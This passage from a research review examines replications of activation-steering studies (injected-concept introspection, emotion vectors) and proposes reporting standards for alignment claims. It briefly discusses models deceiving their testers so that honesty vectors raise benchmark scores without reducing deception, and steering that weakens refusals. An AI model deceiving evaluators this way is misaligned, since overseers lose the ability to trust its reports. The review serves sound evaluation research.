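When the models named a wrong concept, it usually had nothing to do with the injected one. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without knowing what it is, and name the right concept later because steering makes them talk about it. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed detection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less if the injection was in the second half of the model.

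### Partial effects in smaller models

Other replications also found that detecting an injection and naming it do not always occur together. The table shows which parts of the result appeared in each model at selected settings. It cannot be used to rank the models because the denominators and criteria differ.

| Model and source | Claimed detection | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Lindsey | not comparable | about 20% |
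| Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | up to 13.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B at a coefficient of 2, Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B at a coefficient of 4, Macar and colleagues | 39.0% | not comparable |

In November 2026, *Did I See It or Think It?* extended the test to six models that accept images as well as text. Gemma 3 27B reached 38% on the paper's measure of clean introspection at layer 37, the same layer that Macar and colleagues had found best. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from a search and was measured on the same 50 concepts used in that search. But the agreement between two separate searches on the layer is good evidence that the effect in Gemma is real. Qwen3-VL 8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random vectors, but named the concept in only 3.3%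 of trials.

Small models need particular care. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how far an injection raised the score of "Yes" over "No" in a small open model. At all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injection raised it just as much on questions whose answer was plainly no, which explained the whole effect. A test without a yes-or-no answer avoids this problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models which of ten positions in the text had received the injection, and three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

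Even accurate detection may not be introspection in the usual sense. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether a model represents its own internal state or merely reacts to an irregularity and then reports it. Replicating the behaviour does not settle that question for either Claude or Llama.

### The post-training explanation

The 405B post suggests that Anthropic's post-training, rather than model size, produces the effect. Lindsey's data are compatible with this, since the base models tested did no better than their false-alarm rates, but the data don't show that Anthropic's methods in particular are responsible.

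To test the role of post-training, Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a version from each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

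| OLMo 3.1 32B version | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Published version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Published version after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO repeated by Macar and colleagues | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

This is strong evidence that preference training matters in OLMo, because Macar and colleagues changed the training and kept the starting model fixed. It also shows that some detection is possible without anything unique to Anthropic. But Meta used DPO on Llama 3.1 too, so the presence of DPO can't explain a difference between Llama and Claude.

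Post-training can also hide a model's ability to detect injected concepts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts, and so deny injected ones too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a 32B Qwen model, where detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when they told the model accurately how introspection might work.

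A replication that uses only the default model and Lindsey's prompt therefore partly measures how readily the model reports anything unusual. Opus might score higher than Llama because it detects steering more often or because it is less likely to deny detecting it.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post that repeats the experiment on open models, offers a rival explanation. According to a discussion under the 405B post, it attributes the effect to leakage from the context and to changes in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The 405B post's author likes this account but points out that the work includes no Anthropic model, so it can't settle what happens in Claude.

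### Emotion vectors in Claude and Gemma

The second case began with a 2026 Anthropic paper in which Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the vectors were arranged much like people's ratings of emotions. They also reported that steering with the vectors changed the model's preferences and could cause misaligned behaviour. They did not release their code or their stories.

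In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (September 2026), Hollowell rebuilt the emotion vectors in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell lists which choices came from the original study and which did not, and set those that did not without tuning them to make Gemma resemble Claude.

| Step | Disclosed in the original | Filled in by Hollowell |
|---|---|---|
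| Stories | 171 emotions, 100 topics and the exact prompt | 205,200 new stories, again written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Vectors | Average from the 50th token on, minus the average over all emotions | Nothing |
| Removing unrelated variation | Remove the main components of neutral text, up to 50% of its variance | 500 new neutral dialogues, and a separate correction at each layer |
| Layer | About two-thirds of the way through | Layer 31 of 46 |
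| Comparison with people | Published ratings for 45 of the emotions | Fit the components to all 171 emotions first, and a rule for their signs |

Hollowell also had to choose a numerical precision. One common 16-bit format produced invalid numbers at layer 31. Another worked. On a subset of the stories, its vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.999 with those from a 32-bit run, so precision probably made little difference.

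The main figures were close to the original ones. A principal component analysis of the vectors gave one axis running from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and another from calm to aroused ones.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first axis | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance along the second axis | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of the first axis with human ratings of pleasure | 0.81 | 0.72 |
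| Correlation of the second axis with human ratings of arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With only 45 emotions to compare, the 95% interval for Gemma's pleasure correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.81 may be chance. The arousal correlation is the closest to the original, but Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated because the match appeared only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions. When Hollowell refitted the axes to random sets of 27 emotions, the median arousal correlation fell to 0.43.

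The groups of similar emotions also matched reasonably well. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, Gemma's groups agreed with Claude's at 0.66 on average. Repeated runs of the grouping method on Gemma's own vectors agreed with each other at only 0.69, so much of the mismatch with Claude may come from the method rather than the model.

Some of the structure the two models share probably comes from the words in the stories, and many language models might show it. Both models were given stories by the same author, on the same topics and about the same emotions. Even Gemma's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, gave a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasure. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18, so the arousal axis depends more on the model's layers.

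Hollowell tested only this geometry, not whether adding Gemma's "joyful" vector would make the model's text more joyful or change its preferences. A model can arrange its representations of emotions as Claude does but use them differently.

### Steering with reconstructed emotion vectors

Hong tested steering in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a blog post about Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Hong had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Hong then added one emotion vector at a time to the tokens describing half of the activities, at a relative strength of 0.5, and measured how the average rating of those activities changed.

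In Claude, emotion vectors that were more active on preferred activities also raised preferences when added, with a correlation of 0.85. In Llama, the correlation was −0.962, and only 3 of 35 emotions changed the ratings in the expected direction. Hong still counts the correlation as a pass because its magnitude is large. The large magnitude shows that the vectors had a systematic effect, but replicating a causal claim also requires the right sign.

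The effects on Llama were also tiny. Steering towards "blissful" raised Claude's ratings by 212 points on average, while steering towards "content" lowered Llama's by 4.6. Hong attributes the difference to Llama's narrower range of ratings, but the range is only 3.6 times narrower, while the effect is 46 times smaller.

Hong attributes the reversed sign to safety training, arguing that it makes Llama turn sharply against unsafe activities when steered towards a positive emotion. Safety training is unlikely to fully explain the reversal, because Hong's earlier run on the same Llama model, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, gave a correlation of +0.868, and all ten emotions checked had the expected sign. The model's safety training was the same in both runs, so something else in the procedure must have changed the result. Repeating the earlier, larger run with each vector reversed, with random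 vectors and at several strengths would help identify the cause.

So far, the geometry of the emotion vectors has been carefully replicated in an open model, but their causal effect on preferences has not. Any causal effect found later would also have to pass a comparison with unrelated vectors, a test that the GLM-5 experiment failed.

### Who can test the original models?

In the comments on the 405B post, its author and a commenter end up agreeing that the decisive test would have to run on Claude, which only someone at Anthropic could do. That last claim became slightly too pessimistic once Anthropic began admitting outside evaluators. On October 15, 2026, in "An update on independent evaluators", Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.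 Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

This kind of access might be enough to rerun Lindsey's experiment, but the announced terms don't establish that METR may record and edit activations, or that it plans to. They give no such right to the academics and independent researchers who did the replications in this section.

OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, "Our first phase of embedded assessments", covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire and Transluce specialise in studying models' internals, so activation experiments would suit them, but again the general terms don't guarantee any. The assessors couldn't use this arrangement to test introspection in Opus or emotion vectors in Sonnet, because Opus and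 Sonnet are Anthropic models.

Anthropic could make outside replications much more informative without giving anyone access to the weights. For Lindsey's experiment, it could publish the relative strength at the best setting, the success rate for each of the 50 concepts, and the full set of answers. It could also run a protocol that outsiders write in advance, including Lederman and Mahowald's question about another model, and publish the results regardless of the outcome.

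## What a claim of state-of-the-art alignment performance should report

Researchers who call a steering method state of the art are claiming that it beats every other published method on at least one test. If they call the result "alignment performance", they are also claiming that a higher score means the model behaves more as people want. Steering papers often leave out details that readers need to judge either claim.

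### What steering papers leave out

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers on activation steering and closely related methods. Their statistics cover work published up to August 2024. Only 35% of the papers reported how the method changed the model's general abilities. Eight of the ten most used models were Llama models or derivatives. Many papers compared a new method only with early ones that others had already surpassed. Of 87 papers, 60 mainly aimed to improve a method and only 3 to evaluate existing ones.

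The published record also looks far better than the independent re-tests do. For the seven most commonly steered concepts, Wehner and colleagues count 83 successful experiments and 2 failures, and they warn that failures are less likely to be published. If researchers published every success but only one failure in 20, the 2 published failures would represent 40, and the true success rate would be 83 out of 123, or 67%, instead of 98%. Such failures do happen. For sycophancy, their survey cites three papers that controlled it and two that couldn't reproduce this.

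Comparisons with prompting have the same weakness. Steering controlled the target better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7, but most of these comparisons come from papers that propose a steering method. Only 7 comparisons also checked which method did less harm to the model's abilities.

Many groups also test their method on a dataset they built for it, so nobody can tell whether a 10-point gain in one paper is better than a 5-point gain in another. Shared benchmarks have helped, although *Does Steering Break Your Model?* still describes them as fragmented.

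### The TruthfulQA record of 2023

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues reported a state-of-the-art result on TruthfulQA, 18.1 percentage points above the unsteered model. The figure comes from one model, Llama 2 13B Chat, and one method, contrast vectors. For each question, the method runs the model with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and again with "Give an untruthful answer", then adds the difference in activations. This takes more than three times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

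The table gives the accuracy of the 7B and 13B chat models in percent.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, usual scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Unsteered, model rates each answer's truthfulness | 32.2 | 50.3 |
| Modified ActAdd | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Added weight matrices | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The gain is real for these models. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.5 points. Zou and colleagues also computed the fixed vector from general instructions instead of TruthfulQA questions, so the test answers could not leak into it.

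The baseline is the weak point. The usual scoring picks the answer the model gives the highest probability. The second row comes from a different part of the paper, where the unsteered model rated each answer's truthfulness using one of seven phrases. In the 13B model, this change in scoring alone gained 14.4 of the 18.1 points. Over that baseline, contrast vectors gained only 3.7 points in the 13B model, but 15.7 in the 7B model. Zou and colleagues say that directly asking for truthful answers didn't help, but they give no score for it.

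Later work hasn't overturned the result, but gives little reason to extend it to other models. Da Silva and colleagues name the paper among those that tested only a few models. They didn't rerun contrast vectors, but they tested DoLa on the same benchmark and found that a gain in Llama 1 mostly disappeared in other models. Wehner and colleagues found that later methods for steering truthfulness often beat fine-tuning but sometimes lost to prompting. The evidence supports only the claim that contrast vectors set a record on TruthfulQA in 2023 with two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, using three times the usual compute per answer.

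### A reporting standard

Several groups have already proposed parts of a standard. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They measured success by the probability that the direction ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, where 0.5 is chance. On the data used to find it, the direction scored 0.81 in a Qwen pilot and 0.71 in Llama. On new questions, the best scores were 0.58 and 0.55, below the 0.70 minimum they had set in advance.

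Aamir and Bin Adil also ran a positive control, which tests whether the code can find a direction known to exist. The same code scored a perfect 1.0 in both models at detecting whether the user had objected at all. A bug therefore probably doesn't explain the failure, and they published the null result without going on to steer the models.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, propose another check, applying the vector to related tasks that the model already solves. A genuine improvement shouldn't make the model worse at them.

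The table combines these proposals with others. Each source named in the last column recommends the item or includes it in its own protocol. "Inferred" marks an item that follows from known replication failures, not from a published proposal.

| What to report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, numerical precision and chat template | A different template can move the recorded token | Inferred |
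| Contrastive pairs, their number and the token position | Each choice can change the vector | Inferred |
| Layer and relative strength | The same coefficient is a different dose in each model | Raj |
| Number of settings tried for every method, including prompts | More tuning gives a method an unfair lead | Inferred |
| Held-out results, including some on unfamiliar kinds of input | The best of many settings can win by luck | Raj; Wehner and colleagues |
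| Control directions and a positive control | Any large push may have an effect, and broken code may have none | Luo and colleagues; Aamir and Bin Adil |
| Side effects, including on related tasks | The gain may cost more than it is worth | Wehner and colleagues; Yuan and Vlachos |
| Failures, and the spread of effects across inputs | An average can hide reversals | Wehner and colleagues |
| Results for each model family | Effects differ between families | Da Silva and colleagues for wide testing; the rest inferred |
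| Code, vectors and generated answers | Others can find errors and rescore the answers | Code from Luo and colleagues; the rest inferred |

Giving every method the same number of search runs isn't always fair, because a steering method with a layer and a coefficient to choose needs more runs than a prompt with a few possible wordings. Researchers can avoid arguing about the right ratio of runs by reporting each method's best validated score after 1, 5, 20 and 100 runs. Readers can then decide whether it matters if steering overtakes prompting only after 100 runs.

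*SteerCheck* is a good example to follow for the last row. Luo and colleagues released their preregistrations, pass rules, data and stored activations. They also released scripts that regenerate several of the main tables in under a minute on an ordinary CPU, so readers can check part of the analysis without a graphics card.

### Why model families are the sample

A larger set of questions gives a more precise estimate of how a method affects the model tested, but it says nothing about how the effect varies between models. Suppose the true effect differs between families with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and between questions with a standard deviation of 40. With F families and Q questions in each, the standard error of the average effect is

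√(6² / F + 40² / (F × Q))

Testing one family on 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 6.1 points, and using 10,000 questions would reduce it only to 6.0. Testing five families on 200 questions each also takes 1,000 questions in total, but gives a standard error of 3.0 points.

Aamir and Bin Adil's behavioural results show that testing only one model family can be badly misleading. They compared two objections to a correct answer, a plain "Are you sure?" and an emotional appeal. The table shows how often the models switched to a wrong answer after each one.

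| Model | "Are you sure?" | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.8% | 52.4% |

Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they had opposite signs. A researcher who tested only Qwen could have added thousands more questions and become more confident in a conclusion that is false for Llama.

A sign test is the simplest way to treat model families as the sample. The experimenter averages the results within each family and counts the families in which the new method beats the baseline. If the method were equally likely to win or lose in any family, the probability of winning in all n of them would be (1/2)ⁿ.

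| Families won | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.0625 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.031 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0625 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.035 |

With four model families, a method can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 even if it wins in all of them. With five it can, but a single loss raises the number of families needed to eight. Zou and colleagues used two Llama 2 models, which count as one family and give a p-value of 0.5. Raj's four models come from three families, since two are Llamas, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.125.

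The sign test is weak because it ignores the size of the gains. If four families gained 3, 5, 6 and 10 points, a t-test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.013. But the t-test assumes that effects follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution across families, and four numbers are too few to check that.

Passing either test also shows less than "works across language models" suggests. If a method wins in all five families tested, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of families where it wins is only 55%. Winning in all 14 families, the number Da Silva and colleagues covered, would raise that limit to only 81%. Showing that a method wins in at least 90% of families would take 29 wins out of 29.

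These calculations treat families as independent, and they aren't. Developers train on much of the same web text, copy each other's methods and sometimes train one model on another's outputs. Yuan and Vlachos, for example, count Qwen and DeepSeek as separate families, but their DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen3 8B trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. If the effects in any two families have a correlation of ρ, then F families carry about as much information as

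F / (1 + (F − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five families and a correlation of 0.25, that is 2.5. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for steering, so a p-value of 0.031 from five families is best read as somewhat optimistic.

Researchers also need to name the model families and define a win before they see the results. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested steering towards joy in three models that handle text, images and sound. The joy score rose by 0.549 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.415 in Phi-4-Multimodal, but by only 0.022 in MiniCPM-o 4.5, with an interval that included zero. A sign test would count all three as wins, so it shouldn't replace the effect sizes.

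The paper calls MiniCPM a boundary case instead of a simple replication failure, because its activations had looked unusual in other tests too. That may be right, but the layers, which the experimenters matched by relative depth, may also have been wrong for MiniCPM. Either way, the method didn't work on MiniCPM, so it belongs in the count for a claim about models in general.

### Rewriting a claim to fit its evidence

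Suppose an invented paper announces "state-of-the-art alignment across large language models". Its authors tried 60 combinations of layer and coefficient on each model, chose the best on separate questions, and compared it with one untuned prompt and two steering methods from 2023. They report these accuracies on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Unsteered | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 52% | 59% |
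| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 44% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 57% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 60% |

Accuracy on MMLU fell by 1 point on average. A random vector had no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and the authors didn't try one in the other models.

The method beat the unsteered model in all four cases, but those cases cover only three families, so the p-value is 0.125. It beat the prompt in two of the three families, and at least two wins would happen half the time by chance. Even those two wins are doubtful because the method received 60 times as much tuning as the prompt, and a better prompt might close the 2-point gap in Qwen. The comparison leaves out everything published since 2023, so it doesn't support "state of the art", and the only evidence for "alignment" is one multiple-choice test.

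A version that fits the evidence would read: "With settings tuned for each model, steering raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 6 to 11 points in four chat models (3 to 9 billion parameters) from three families. It scored higher than a single untuned prompt in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. MMLU accuracy fell by 1 point on average, and other side effects are unknown. A random-vector control in one model had no effect."

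This would make the abstract less exciting, but replicators would know what to expect. They could also see which experiments would strengthen the claim most. Tuning the prompt would take very little work, and testing two more model families would make it possible for a sign test to reach significance.

### Can small groups afford this?

Testing small models this thoroughly does not require a large laboratory. Aamir and Bin Adil, who are independent researchers, used Apple-silicon hardware to test two model families with held-out questions, shuffled labels and a positive control.

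Saving the generated text also let them fix a scoring error without regenerating the conversations, which had taken hours. Their first scoring run marked every answer from a 1.5B model as correct, which was impossible. The program had searched the judge's verdicts for "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". They could grade the saved conversations again in minutes.

With the shortlist of layers from Hundia and colleagues, searching five families would take 75 steering runs per behaviour, fewer than the 110 needed to search one family in full. However, for survival instinct in free-form answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the shortlist's result was 0.26 below the best layer's on a scale from 0 to 1.

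The objection is stronger for human ratings and for models with 70 billion parameters or more, where even a short search is expensive. A group that can't afford this work can still publish a sound result about the models it did test, but it needs broad testing to claim that the result holds more widely. If the group releases its pairs and code, others can test more families later.

### When one model is enough

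Another objection is that a method need only work on the model where people use it. This is correct, and the test sample should then come from that use. A company that steers one model in a customer-service product needs evidence about how that model handles its customers' questions. It would learn much more from testing the model on 2,000 of those questions than from results on five other model families.

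The company would need to test side effects more thoroughly than a research paper usually does, since its customers will run into them. It would also need to repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. The objection supports a narrow claim about one model, but not a paper that tests one model and puts "language models" in its title. It also doesn't help someone choosing a method for a different model.

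### A higher score or a better-aligned model?

A method could satisfy everything in the table and still not make a model better aligned. Yuan and Vlachos show how a benchmark can be misleading. They asked models whether one statement entails or contradicts another. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama 3.2 1B answered "entailment" every time, so it was almost perfect on the entailment questions and always wrong on the contradiction questions.

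Adding a steering vector only to the contradiction questions raised accuracy on them to 100% in all four models tested, with no side effects on the other questions. But this required knowing the type of each question in advance. When the vector was also added to entailment questions in Llama, accuracy on those fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to many of them. The vector had mostly made one word more likely, and on three other reasoning benchmarks, raising that word's score had the same effect as steering.

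A sign test on the original benchmark would have counted four wins out of four. Testing more families helps rule out a result that is peculiar to one model, but it doesn't help if the benchmark gives high scores for the wrong thing in every model.

TruthfulQA scores only whether the chosen answer is true. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids saying false things, from an honest one, which says what it believes. They interpret their gain on TruthfulQA as increased honesty, partly because they could often read the right answer from the model's activations when its output was wrong. But many of TruthfulQA's correct answers reject a popular belief, so a vector that made the model more sceptical of everything could also raise the score. Questions where the popular belief is true would help distinguish increased honesty from general scepticism.

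Zou and colleagues also trained small weight matrices to make Llama 2 7B Chat less immoral and less inclined to seek power, then had it play 30 text-based games. Its immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its average reward hardly changed (19.5 to 19.4). The 13B model showed similar declines. These changes are modest, but they come from choices made over a whole game, so they are more relevant to alignment than accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

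Improving one safety-related behaviour can also worsen another. Wehner and colleagues cite experiments in which steering towards happiness made a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and steering away from harmfulness made a model less helpful. Researchers making a claim about "alignment" would therefore have to cover several such behaviours and explain how they weigh them, which a narrower claim, such as one about "sycophancy on factual questions", would not require.

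The hardest case is a model that deceives the people testing it. Experimenters often build an honesty vector by telling a model to be honest in some prompts and dishonest in others. Wehner and colleagues point out that in a deceptive model, such prompts might activate a representation of "the human wants me to be honest" instead of "I will be honest". A vector for the first representation could raise scores on an honesty benchmark without making the model less deceptive. Ruling this out would require tests in which the model has something to gain by lying and the experimenters know the truth. Their survey cites one attempt to uncover and steer deception, which failed.
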